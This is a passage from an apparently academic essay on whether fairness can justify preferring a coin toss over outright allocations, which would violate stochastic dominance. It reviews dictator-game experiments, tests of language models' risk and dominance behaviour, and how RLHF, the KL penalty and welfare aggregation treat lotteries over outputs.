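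Garrabrant replies that when the offer doesn't come, the couple don't want to switch. Bob did very well in the possible worlds where they moved to California, so he can accept a worse result in this one. Garrabrant calls such agents updateless, because they keep following the policy that was best before they learned how things turned out. They know that California is no longer possible, but they still take that possibility into account.

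His defence goes further than resolute choice, because the couple need not have made a plan. In another version of the story, Bob gets the offer, the two decide to go to California without discussing alternatives, and then the employer's money disappears overnight. They ask what they would have agreed to if they had considered this possibility in advance, and they move to Atlanta. Gustafsson's objection that an old plan is no reason to act doesn't apply directly, since there was no plan. But the couple now have to decide how far back to imagine the agreement, and their utilities don't determine this. They choose Atlanta if they imagine agreeing last week, when California had an 80% chance, but Boston if they imagine agreeing years ago, when its chance was 5%.

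A critic of Garrabrant's example replies that the couple don't need a new theory of rationality, because they can have an ordinary utility function that depends on whether Bob received the offer. Atlanta without an offer might be worth 0.5 to them and Boston without an offer 0.4, even though they would prefer Boston if there had never been any prospect of a job. They then maximize expected utility, choose Atlanta as their fallback and don't want to change their minds later. This avoids the pump as effectively as updatelessness does and makes it easier to say what the couple care about.

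But Garrabrant's preferences depend on more than whether an offer came. If no offer came, the couple would choose Boston after a 5% chance of California and Atlanta after an 80% chance. The utility function must therefore depend on how good a chance Bob had, so this reply is another way of redescribing the outcome.

Other critics ask why Bob doesn't compensate Alice. If the couple could move to the city with the larger total benefit and share the gain, both might do better than under any lottery. Garrabrant agrees that if they can do this, they should maximize the sum of their utilities at the going rate of exchange. He chose the example of where to spend a lifetime because he thinks compensation would be difficult in that case.

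A related puzzle concerns two AI systems that want to merge. One wants at least 60% of the universe to be paperclips, and the other wants at least 60% to be staples. A successor that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal had the better prospects, so the system with the other goal would refuse to merge. They could instead toss a coin that both trust and build a successor with only the winner's goal, which gives each a chance of success. The successor maximizes expected utility and has no reason to toss again, and the losing system no longer exists to ask for another toss.

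### What an exploiter needs

The sums a seller can extract from the parent show how much each condition matters. Suppose she starts with a free toss, and the seller announces he will offer ten more at $1 each. She ranks the children's wins equally, as before.

| The parent | What she pays |
|---|---|
| ignores history and doesn't look ahead | $10 |
| ignores history and looks ahead | $1, at the last offer |
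| ignores history but binds herself beforehand at no cost | $0 |
| counts the chances the children have already had | $0 |

The seller collects the full $10 only if the parent has history-independent preferences, lacks foresight, cannot commit herself and keeps receiving offers. Foresight reduces her loss to $1, and she would pay any sum below $1 in advance to cancel the offers. If her preferences depend on history, the seller earns nothing, because the parent has already had the fair toss she wanted. Even a parent who ignores history can protect herself by handing over the treat as soon as the first coin lands.

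## What people and language models choose

Economists use the dictator game to test whether people have the parent's preference. One subject, the dictator, decides how much money another subject, the recipient, gets. The dictator usually picks a sure division, but in probabilistic versions the dictator sets the odds between two divisions and can make either one certain.

### Dictators who set the odds

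In one experiment, dictators saw pairs of divisions and chose the probability of each, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In one pair, the dictator got $20 and the recipient nothing, or the reverse. A dictator who prefers getting the $20 but chooses a 70% chance of it picks a strictly dominated lottery, like the finder who tosses for the football ticket. About 55% of the subjects always chose whatever paid them most, so at most about 45% can have mixed in this pair, meaning they gave both divisions some chance. Some subjects also mixed between an unequal division and nothing for either person. Saito's formula rules that out, because one of the sure options is always best in such a pair.

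Other experiments compare giving chances with giving money. Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2013), in *Dictating the Risk*, found that dictators who gave more in the standard dictator game were more likely to equalize chances, but that dictators generally gave less when the recipient's payment was risky. They concluded that neither a concern for equal chances nor a concern for equal results can explain the choices alone. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *Give Me a Chance!*, had dictators share chances of winning a prize with another person. Some gave chances away even when only one of the two could win, which violates strict dominance if they preferred to win the prize themselves.

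*Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (Hashidate and Yoshihara, 2026) reports the results of another test of mixing, run by Filiz-Ozbay, Ozbay and Vu (2025). The 104 dictators in the test could keep $10, split it equally or give it all away. They faced four menus, one with all three options and one with each pair, and assigned a probability to every option. In at least one menu, 83% of them mixed options instead of choosing one for certain. Saito's model accounts for the choices of 27% of the dictators, and Epstein and Segal's quadratic formula for 41%. Both models predict that a dictator will use at most two of the three options, but many gave some probability to all three.

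A subject who mixes when she could have had either division for certain shows only that she considers the mixture at least as good as each. The share of people who strictly prefer a mixture to both sure divisions is therefore at most 83% in the experiment with four menus and at most 45% for the $20 pair, and it could be much lower.

### Other reasons to mix

Careless subjects should mix everywhere, including between $10 for each person and nothing for either. Only five subjects in the experiment with eleven probabilities did that, so carelessness probably explains little of the mixing elsewhere.

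Indifference is a more plausible rival explanation for the parent, who by assumption finds the two results equally good, than for a dictator whose own money is at stake. A dictator who mixed in all four of the $10 menus out of indifference would have to find keeping the money, splitting it and giving it away equally good. Experimenters could settle the question by offering a small bonus for choosing a sure division, which an indifferent subject would take.

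Krawczyk and Le Lec later argued that risk aversion can explain several of Brock, Lange and Ozbay's findings. A dictator who dislikes risk values a 50% chance of $10 at less than $5, so she may change her gift when chances of money replace sure money, even if she doesn't care about equal chances. But risk aversion can't explain why someone would randomize between two sure divisions, because randomizing adds risk.

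Some people also like to randomize when fairness isn't involved. Hashidate and Yoshihara cite laboratory experiments and a field study of applicants to German universities, who randomized over the schools they ranked. An experiment on fairness therefore needs a comparable private choice to measure how much people would randomize anyway.

The remaining explanation is that dictators want to avoid responsibility. A dictator who wants the money may find it uncomfortable to commit to keeping it when an equal split is available. If she lets a lottery partly decide, she avoids that commitment and still has a good chance of keeping the money. The recipient also gets a chance, but that isn't why she mixes.

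### Changing the menu

Hashidate and Yoshihara propose a way to separate the wish to avoid commitment from a concern for fair chances. The relevant feature of a menu in their model is its "normative ceiling", the most generous option it contains. A higher ceiling makes a dictator's probabilities less responsive to her own money.

In their numerical example, the dictator chooses her probabilities so that the log odds of any two options, ln[p/(1 − p)] for an option with probability p, differ by the difference in how much she keeps, divided by γ. Here γ = e^(G/5), where G is the amount the recipient gets under the most generous option. When she can only keep the $10 or split it, G is 5 and γ is 2.72, so the log odds differ by 5/2.72 = 1.84. If she can also give everything away, γ rises to 7.39 and the log odds of the same two options differ by only 0.68.

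| Options available | Keep $10 | Split equally | Give $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, split | 71.5% | 28.5% | |
| Keep, give | 66.3% | | 33.7% |
| Split, give | | 58.4% | 41.6% |
| All three | 48.3% | 32.2% | 19.5% |

Adding "give" to the first menu raises the probability of an equal split from 28.5% to 32.2%. This violates Regularity, the principle that adding an option never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. No other addition in the table violates it, because the other two pairs already contain the most generous option.

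Suppose a dictator cares only about expected amounts and wants $7 for herself and $3 for the recipient. If she can only keep or split the money, she has to keep it with probability 40% and split it with probability 60%. If she can also give it all away, she can reach the same expected amounts by keeping it with probability 70% and giving it away with probability 30%. Any other mixture that gives her $7 on average has her keep the money at least 40% of the time and split it at most 60% of the time. The new option can therefore only make her more likely to keep the money and less likely to split it, which is the reverse of what the normative ceiling predicts.

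In the experiment by Filiz-Ozbay and her colleagues, 42% of the dictators violated Regularity. That figure alone supports neither motive, because it doesn't show which option became more likely. It does count against standard models of random choice, which imply that nobody violates Regularity, and against a leading model of deliberate mixing, which implies that everyone who mixes does. A more permissive model fits 79% of the subjects, but only because it lets the cost of mixing vary without restriction from menu to menu.

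If the parent wants Benjamin to have a chance, she should be just as pleased when a neighbour tosses the coin for her, whereas a dictator who mixes to avoid committing herself has no reason to care whether someone else's decision involved a coin.

### Dominance in private gambles

People also violate dominance when they gamble for themselves, but for different reasons. In *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance*, Williams (2023) analysed choices by undergraduates in California, who each completed 56 trials across six kinds of task. They could choose a dominated option in five of the six kinds.

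In the budget-line task, a subject divides a budget between two assets, each of which pays out in a different one of two states. Suppose the states are equally likely, and the first asset costs 0.4 per unit and the second 0.6. With a budget of 12, she can buy 7.5 units of the first and 15 of the second. But 15 units of the first and 7.5 of the second would give her the same chances of the same payments for 10.5. She could spend the remaining 1.5 on more of either asset, so her original choice is strictly dominated whatever her attitude to risk.

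The "budget jars" in the table are a version of this task with sliders. In the price-list tasks, subjects choose between a safer and a riskier lottery in each of six rows, and switching back and forth implies a dominated choice.

| Task | Opportunities | Violations | Rate | Rate for random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget line | 1,960 | 263 | 13.4% | 38.8% |
| Budget jars, keeping cash allowed | 1,278 | 131 | 10.3% | 38.9% |
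| Budget jars, all cash spent | 1,247 | 135 | 10.8% | 38.8% |
| Price list in words | 280 | 23 | 8.2% | 90.4% |
| Price list drawn as dots | 140 | 21 | 15.0% | 90.0% |

Most violations in the budget tasks were small. Many subjects clicked on the budget line a few dozen pixels from an undominated option. Williams classifies about 1% of the relevant choices as major violations, and 77% of subjects made none. He also simulated agents with unsteady attitudes to risk. The human subjects violated dominance more often than these agents in most tasks, but made fewer major violations.

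This looks like imprecision, and hardly anyone seems to want the dominated option. We can't tell from these results whether people accept dominance for social lotteries, because the outcomes are amounts of the subject's own money and nobody else has a claim to them. But experimenters can use the results as a baseline for error. If 10% of subjects prefer a coin toss to both outright gifts, that could be ordinary error. The parent's preference should be easy to distinguish from a slip, because she would choose the toss repeatedly and pay for it.

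### Whether people want to obey dominance

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people whether they wanted to follow dominance and other axioms. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, describe the experiment and reanalyse its data. In the first stage, 110 laboratory subjects saw intuitive diagrams of eighteen rules. Six were standard axioms (including dominance, independence and transitivity), six were their opposites, and six were distractors. If a subject selected a rule, the experimenters might later use it to make choices for her that determined her pay. Subjects selected the axioms 85% of the time and their opposites 10% of the time.

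In the second stage the subjects made lottery choices, 17 of which could violate an axiom and four of which tested dominance. Wanting to follow an axiom didn't help them do so. They violated axioms they had selected in 30% of the choices and axioms they hadn't selected in 24%. The difference isn't significant once Bayle and colleagues account for repeated choices by the same person.

In the last stage the experimenters pointed out each conflict between a rule and a choice. The subject could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

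| Selected rule | Conflicting choices | Changed the choice to fit | Dropped the rule | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An axiom | 468 | 218 | 59 | 191 |
| The opposite of an axiom | 124 | 25 | 44 | 55 |

Among the subjects who resolved a conflict between an axiom and their choice, 79% kept the axiom and changed the choice. When the conflict was with one of the opposite rules, 36% kept the rule and changed the choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck inferred that people regard many of their violations of the axioms as mistakes.

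Bayle and colleagues find that this result comes from just two axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. For dominance, they find no robust difference between the axiom and its opposite. They suggest that people have trouble recognizing violations that involve compound lotteries. The data are also thin, because if 10% of 110 subjects select an opposite rule, that is an average of eleven people per rule, and only those who then violate the rule enter the comparison. Bayle and colleagues' own experiment with 451 people tested only the independence of irrelevant alternatives. So people say they want to obey dominance when their own money is at stake, but it's unclear whether they see their violations as mistakes.

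This experiment doesn't bear directly on social lotteries either. Someone can endorse dominance for sums of money and reject it when two children want the same treat. But experimenters could use the same three stages with a rule such as "if you don't mind which child wins, don't pay for a coin toss". A parent who selects this rule, pays for a toss and then withdraws the payment has made a mistake by her own standards. If she drops the rule instead, she has thought about dominance and rejected it.

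### How language models handle risk

Researchers have given many similar tests to language models. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models for completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence in *Sparks of Rationality*. Models that write out their reasoning before answering satisfied these axioms more often than models that answer immediately. One small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, chose between gambles almost entirely by expected value. It also strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown one, although the prompt gave no reason to think the unknown chance was worse. A model like this might prefer a fair coin to a coin loaded in an unknown direction.

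An agent whose preferences are transitive and satisfy independence must also respect dominance. But an agent that usually satisfies both axioms when they are tested on separate sets of questions may still violate dominance, since its remaining violations could be the ones that allow this. The results also depend on the prompt. When Tak and colleagues told models to be slightly afraid, the models never gambled.

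In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between assets described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. Each model had to answer with a single label. For some models, they could also read the internal scores behind the labels, which measure how strongly a model favours one option. The models almost never chose an asset with a lower expected return and a higher risk than another on offer. All twelve were averse to risk, though to different degrees. Qwen3-4B was nearly risk-neutral, but it reasoned before answering, while these twelve had to answer at once.

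An agent can pass Buchanan and Foster's test by rejecting assets that are worse in both respects, yet still violate stochastic dominance. Suppose it ranks gambles by their average minus 1.5 times their standard deviation, and must choose between a sure $50 and a coin toss that pays $50 or $100. The toss strictly dominates, but its standard deviation is $25, compared with zero for the sure payment. The agent gives the toss a score of 37.5 and the sure payment 50, so it chooses the dominated option.

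A psychological experiment provides a better test of dominance, though the paper reporting it doesn't describe it that way. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues gave the Cambridge Gambling Task to five models and 120 people. A coin lies in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player bets on a colour. If six boxes are red, a bet on blue has a 40% chance of winning instead of 60%, so it is strictly dominated by a bet of the same size on red. The models bet on the more common colour almost every time, while people often didn't when the numbers of red and blue boxes were close. The models differed greatly in how much they staked, from under 30% to around 90%, but dominance doesn't determine how much to stake. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do at least as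 well.

Models can make worse choices when a prompt describes human behaviour. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, with equal objective value. The models then chose between a sure sum in one currency and a coin toss between 10 Tenits and 10 Tanas. If the currencies are equally good, the toss always pays the equivalent of 10, so it strictly dominates a sure payment of 8 or 5. Yet when the prompt said that people preferred one currency, the models chose a sure sum more often if it was in that currency, though less so when the sum was small.

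The parent errs in the other direction, if she errs at all, since she gives something up for a toss between two results she considers equal. Whether either case violates dominance depends on how the outcomes are described. A model that really values Tenits more than Tanas doesn't violate dominance by accepting fewer of them. But the models had no reason to value one currency more, except that people supposedly did. They even copied a preference when the reported choices, such as people taking 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, were no evidence of one. A model that recommends a coin toss for Abigail and Benjamin might likewise be repeating what people usually say about such cases.

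### Choices that don't fit one ranking

Dominance presupposes a ranking of sure outcomes, and it isn't obvious that a language model has one. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) sets two standards for whether a model ranks seven moral principles by how bad it is to violate them. The strict standard requires the model's judgements to agree with a single ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair of principles, and the loose standard requires at least 50%.

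Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for a single ranking behind the choices of seven language models. The models compared 50 items two at a time in each of four areas: which joke is funnier, which city is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. The last set comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. The researchers varied the wording, labels and order of the options.

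Suppose a model's choices come from one ranking plus random noise. If it chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time each, it should choose x over z at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. GPT-OSS 20B violated this condition badly. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Across models and subjects, Chawla and colleagues found more violations than a single noisy ranking could explain.

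They propose that a model switches between several consistent rankings. On the Moral Machine questions, the estimated number of rankings was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.6 for human respondents and 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B. Switching can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma's choices also failed the test for a single ranking. The inconsistencies also occurred on questions about city populations, which have one correct answer, so they don't have to come from conflicting values.

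Switching matters for the parent's case because it can look like indifference. A model that chooses Abigail half the time and Benjamin half the time may rate them as equally deserving, or it may firmly prefer one child on each occasion, but not always the same one.

### Models asked to allocate a kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing whether language models prefer a fair draw. They gave models 14 choices from an earlier study of people, each between two patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. Each model went through the set 60 times.

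People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for eight models. The models generally agreed with people about age and drinking, but they often disagreed about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer. The difference in how much answers varied is hard to interpret, because the human figure combines different people while each model's figure comes from asking one model repeatedly. The human figure doesn't show that each person was undecided. However, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap (2026)* cites studies in which individual people's answers to kidney questions were unstable as well as diverse.

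Dickerson and colleagues then added a third option, such as tossing a coin, for respondents who couldn't decide. Unlike people, the models rarely chose it. This is some evidence that these models, since superseded, had no strong preference for lotteries. But the patients had different characteristics, so a model that ranks one patient's claim higher has a reason to reject the coin even if it values fair chances. A model that does choose the coin might only be unsure, whereas the parent isn't unsure when she tosses and wouldn't describe the toss as a failure to decide.

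### Three comparisons that would test it

No published experiment appears to test whether a language model violates dominance for the sake of fairness. Three comparisons would be enough. The experimenter would ask the model to choose between giving the treat to Abigail (A) and giving it to Benjamin (B), between the coin toss and A, and between the coin toss and B.

| Chooser | A or B | Toss or A | Toss or B | Sum of the two toss shares |
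|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects dominance and prefers A | A | A | Toss | 1 |
| Respects dominance and finds A and B equal | Either | Either | Either | 0 to 2 |
| Switches rankings, with A first 70% of the time | A, 70% | Toss, 30% | Toss, 70% | 1 |
| The parent, if A and B tie | Either | Toss | Toss | 2 |
| The parent, if she slightly prefers A | A | Toss | Toss | 2 |

The last column adds the share of answers that favour the toss over A to the share that favour it over B. Anyone who respects dominance and has a favourite must choose the toss over exactly one of the outright gifts, so the sum is 1, even if their favourite changes between answers. An indifferent chooser could produce any sum from 0 to 2, but a small bonus attached to both outright gifts would bring that sum down to 0. Random errors pull the sum towards 1 and can't push it above 1. With the bonus in place, a sum clearly above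 1 would be evidence that the chooser, whether a model or a person, prefers the toss to both outright gifts.

The toss has to be a separate option, with a real coin or random-number generator. Asking a model to choose a child many times and counting the answers isn't enough. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. None did so reliably without a tool for generating random numbers, even with a record of their own earlier choices. With the tool, they came close to the stated probabilities.

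Foster also had the models play a game in which each player does best by being unpredictable. When the payoffs gave them no reason to favour either action, they nearly always picked the one listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster listed each action first half the time, Gemma 4 chose the two actions equally often overall without ever randomising. In the three comparisons, a model with this habit would choose the toss half the time against each gift if the experimenter alternated the order. The sum would be 1, so the habit would not be mistaken for a preference for fairness.

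Repeating the same prompt adds little information. In 65 of 72 versions of the game with unequal prizes, Gemma gave the same answer in all 40 replies. An experimenter would learn more by varying the wording and the story, and by including stories unlike Machina's or the kidney case, since the model may be repeating a familiar answer to those.

A model might also choose the toss because it looks like the neutral or cautious answer. To check, the experimenter could offer a toss to decide which of two identical cakes Abigail gets, with the same bonus for choosing a cake outright. Nobody gains a chance from that toss, so a model that still chooses it prefers coin tosses in general. If the model tosses only when Benjamin has something to gain, it behaves like the parent. The experimenter could then tell the model that Benjamin has lost and offer another toss. A model that accepts is ignoring the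 chance he has already had, and would also accept the seller's repeated offers.

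## What learning methods assume about lotteries

The three comparisons test what a trained model chooses, but its developers have already decided how their method treats lotteries. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a function, called a reward model, to people's comparisons of single outputs. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly on the reward model. The language model's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for each prompt, so for any one prompt it is a lottery over outputs.

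### Averages that no rater has confirmed

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the probability that a person chooses output y over output z is

1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))),

where r is the reward. If 55% of people choose y, the fitted gap between the rewards is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training then values a policy π at its expected reward, Σ π(y)r(y).

This is expected utility with r as the utility function, so it respects dominance over the reward model's ranking of outputs, whatever the raters answered. Suppose the two outputs are "give the treat to Abigail" and "give it to Benjamin", and p is the probability of the first. A developer could instead value the policy at its expected reward plus kp(1 − p), as the parent does. The extra term is zero when either output is certain, so every value of k fits the raters' comparisons equally well. A rater with the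 parent's preferences can therefore give the same answers as one who maximizes expected utility.

The sizes of the gaps between rewards are also a guess when applied to lotteries. With the Bradley–Terry formula, they are estimated from how consistently people choose between single outputs, not from choices between lotteries. If 73% choose y over x and 73% choose z over y, the rewards are about 0, 1 and 2, so ranking lotteries by average reward makes a coin toss between x and z exactly as good as y. The same people might much prefer y. Wrong gap sizes can't cause a violation of dominance, because averaging any increasing function of r also respects it, but they can reverse the ranking of two lotteries when neither dominates the other.

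In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize the assumption that a reward or utility function represents human preferences well. They find this assumption in RLHF, in direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model, and in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. The usual model of noisy choice makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^(βE[U]), where E[U] is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses. Even if fitted to comparisons between lotteries, this model would fail to capture the parent's preference. Its log odds for the toss against Abigail's win are the opposite of its log odds for the toss against Benjamin's win, so its probabilities of choosing the toss in the two comparisons always add up to 1. For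 a parent who always chooses the toss, they should add up to 2, and the best the model can do is treat her as indifferent.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization*, state a similar assumption in their theory of DPO. In their framework, the probability of choosing a lottery over an alternative is the weighted average of the probabilities for the lottery's possible outputs. If people never abstain, this gives

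P(toss over Abigail) = ½ × ½ + ½ × P(Benjamin over Abigail)

P(toss over Benjamin) = ½ × P(Abigail over Benjamin) + ½ × ½,

and the sum is again 1. The rule is plain arithmetic if a chance device draws an output before the rater sees it. Zhou and colleagues also allow raters to compare lotteries directly, provided that they reduce compound lotteries to overall probabilities. The parent does reduce them, since V depends only on the children's overall chances, but she violates the averaging rule. Averaging is therefore an additional assumption about people.

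### What finite data can refute

In *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, Lim and Strzalecki (2026) use a result by Peter Fishburn to determine when a finite set of choices is consistent with expected utility. They write each choice of P over Q as the vector P − Q. Some utility function fits all the choices if and only if no weighted average of these vectors is zero. This condition is necessary because, if a utility function u fits, each chosen option has a higher expected utility than the rejected one. Any weighted average of these differences in expected utility is then positive, but it would be zero if the same weighted average of the vectors were zero.

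Two choices by the parent already fail the test. With Abigail's chance written first, the toss is (½, ½), and the vectors are

toss − Abigail = (−½, ½)

toss − Benjamin = (½, −½).

Their average is zero. A program that checked only the usual independence axiom would miss this, because that axiom compares a pair of lotteries with mixtures of the same pair, and the two choices contain no such mixtures. Lim and Strzalecki make this point about Allais's gambles and propose a stronger axiom, under which someone who chooses P₁ over Q₁ must also choose P₂ over Q₂ whenever P₂ − Q₂ is a positive multiple of P₁ − Q₁. Benjamin's win minus the toss equals the toss minus Abigail's win, so a parent who chooses the toss over Abigail's win must choose Benjamin's win over the toss.

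The test treats every choice as a strict preference, since complete indifference would explain any data. The small bonus from the earlier experiment is useful here. Let A⁺ and B⁺ be the children's outright wins with a bonus. If the parent chooses the toss over both A⁺ and B⁺, and also prefers A⁺ to A and B⁺ to B, then

(toss − A⁺) + (toss − B⁺) + (A⁺ − A) + (B⁺ − B) = 0,

and indifference between the toss and the outright gifts can no longer explain her choices.

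Comparisons of single outputs can fail the test only if they contain a cycle, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. Without a cycle, a developer can always number the outputs in an order that fits. Cycles are common in majority preferences. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) study at least three raters who rank responses at random, with some responses favoured over others, in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. In this setting, the probability of a majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, and no reward model can represent a majority preference with a cycle. But a developer can't learn how people value chances from a cycle.

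Choices between lotteries can't test expected utility by themselves if the prizes are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Lim and Strzalecki prove that such choices fit expected utility with probability 1, whatever the subjects choose. They checked the largest collection of these choices and found that none of the 4,741 people who answered at least two questions violated expected utility, and that no possible answers would have violated it. When they also required that more money be better, the questions could reveal a violation for 2,035 people, of whom 414 committed one. To detect the parent's preference, a developer has to deliberately reuse the same outcomes in several lotteries. Ordinary preference data rarely do this, since most prompts come with new outputs.

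### The divergence penalty

Developers rarely maximize expected reward alone. The usual RLHF objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the language model as it was before this stage of training:

J(π) = Σ π(y)r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)].

Here π₀ is the reference policy and β is now the weight of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Suppose there are two outputs with rewards 1 and 0.8, β is 1, and the reference policy picks each half the time.

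| Probability of the better output | Expected reward | Penalty | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| 55% | 0.910 | 0.005 | 0.905 |
| 50% | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 0% | 0.800 | 0.693 | 0.107 |

Always picking the better output strictly dominates every other policy, yet it scores far below a nearly even mixture. With a uniform reference, setting the slope of J to zero gives ln[p/(1 − p)] = (1 − 0.8)/β = 0.2, so the best policy picks the better output with probability p of about 55%. In general, the best policy makes π(y) proportional to π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β).

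The objective closely resembles the parent's formula. With a uniform reference, the penalty is β times the difference between ln 2 and the entropy −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Like kp(1 − p), entropy is zero when either result is certain and highest at even chances. But entropy's slope is infinite at both ends, so the best policy always gives the worse output some probability. With β = 1, a reward gap of 5 leaves that output a 0.7% chance, while the parent stops tossing once her gap reaches k.

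The penalty is a form of regularization, a deliberate restraint on optimization that protects against errors. Developers use it to prevent over-optimization of the reward and to preserve the quality of the language, according to *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). A reward model is least reliable for outputs unlike those that raters compared, and unrestrained training can produce outputs that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. A developer with a perfect reward model would have much less reason to use the penalty. With β at 0.1, the better output's probability rises to 88%, and it approaches 100% as β approaches zero.

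The penalty can also distribute chances unfairly. If a win for either child earns the same reward but the reference policy gives Abigail the treat nine times out of ten, the best policy does so too. The chances also depend on how many wordings each outcome has. If the reference policy divides its probability equally among three outputs, two of which give Abigail the treat in different words, then with equal rewards she gets it two thirds of the time under the best policy.

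One can still include the penalty in the outcomes by giving each output the adjusted reward r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]. At the optimum in the example, both outputs have the same adjusted reward, 0.905. Developers use this quantity in calculations, but it fails Broome's test as a redescription of the outcome, because an output's becoming more probable in training gives users no reason to value it less.

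*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that the trained policy dominates the policy it started from if training works as intended and the reward contains no errors. The factor e^(r(y)/β) rises with the reward, so training moves probability from worse outputs to better ones. A developer who accepts the penalty gets a policy that dominates the old one but is still strictly dominated by always giving the best output.

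Nash learning from human feedback mixes for a different reason. Developers train two language models against each other, each to produce the response that raters would choose over the other's. Suppose three raters rank three responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each response loses to one of the others two thirds of the time, while an equal mixture wins half the time against any of them. Liu and colleagues prove that, without a penalty, Nash learning mixes exactly when no response wins a majority against every other. If there are no ties, any such mixture includes at least three responses. With only two children to choose from, Nash learning therefore gives every treat to the one that a majority favours, even if the majority is 51%. RLHF without a penalty also tends to settle on one response, whether or not that response is a majority winner.

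### Welfare of expected returns and expected welfare

A system that serves several people can score its outputs separately for each of them. A person's return is the total reward she receives over an episode. Designers can measure welfare by the geometric mean of these returns, which for two people is the square root of their product. They can apply this measure to each person's expected return, or they can apply it to the actual returns from each episode and average the results.

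| Policy | Expected returns | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (9, 1) | 9, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Always (1, 9) | 1, 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Even mixture of the two | 5, 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Always (4, 4) | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only the welfare of expected returns favours mixing. This measure is Garrabrant's geometric rationality for two people with equal weights. It violates strict dominance over the welfare ranking because it ranks the mixture above a guaranteed (4, 4), even though both possible results of the mixture have a welfare of only 3. Expected welfare respects dominance over that ranking and is indifferent to the toss. The two measures correspond to ex ante and ex post fairness, respectively.

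Many designers avoid the choice, perhaps without noticing it, by adding up weighted rewards. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) does this for RLHF with several objectives, using weights that sum to 1. The order of calculation then doesn't matter, because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums. With equal weights, (9, 1), (1, 9) and their mixture all score 5, while a guaranteed (4, 4) scores 4. Neither sharing chances nor equalizing results raises the score in itself.

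If the same two people use the system repeatedly, expected welfare can also favour variety. Over two rounds, independent tosses give total returns of (10, 10) half the time and (18, 2) or (2, 18) otherwise, for an expected welfare of ½(10) + ½(6) = 8. Alternating guarantees (10, 10), for a welfare of 10. A designer who measures expected welfare over the whole period therefore alternates, as a parent who has a treat to give every day can.

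Reinforcement learning usually relies on a scalar Markov reward, a single number that depends only on the current step. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, determine which preferences over sequences of events such rewards can express. Besides completeness, transitivity and independence, they require memorylessness: an event that has already happened either leaves the ranking of all possible continuations unchanged or makes the agent indifferent among them. Preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when the utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ is

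u(e, τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ).

Without continuity, r and u may be lists of numbers, and Γ(e) is a matrix. The agent compares the lists lexicographically, so a later entry matters only if all the earlier ones tie. If continuity also holds, r and u are single numbers and Γ(e) is a nonnegative multiplier.

Applied to the three ways of combining returns, the theorem gives three different answers:

- A weighted sum satisfies all the axioms, so a scalar Markov reward can express it.
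- Expected welfare satisfies independence but not memorylessness. At the start, (9, 1) and (1, 9) are equally good. After one round of (9, 1), the total is (10, 10) if (1, 9) follows and (18, 2) if (9, 1) follows, so the tie is broken.
- The welfare of expected returns violates independence, because a mixture of two equally good results is better than either. No reward on these events can express it, whether scalar or lexicographic.

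A designer can make per-round rewards represent expected welfare by letting them depend on the running totals and setting each one to that round's increase in welfare. If the first round gives (9, 1) and earns 3, the second earns 7 for (1, 9) but 3 for another (9, 1). Tan and colleagues suggest related devices, such as reward machines, for preferences that extend over time. Running totals can't do this for the welfare of expected returns, because it depends on what people would have received if chance events had gone differently.

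### Asking people which lotteries they accept

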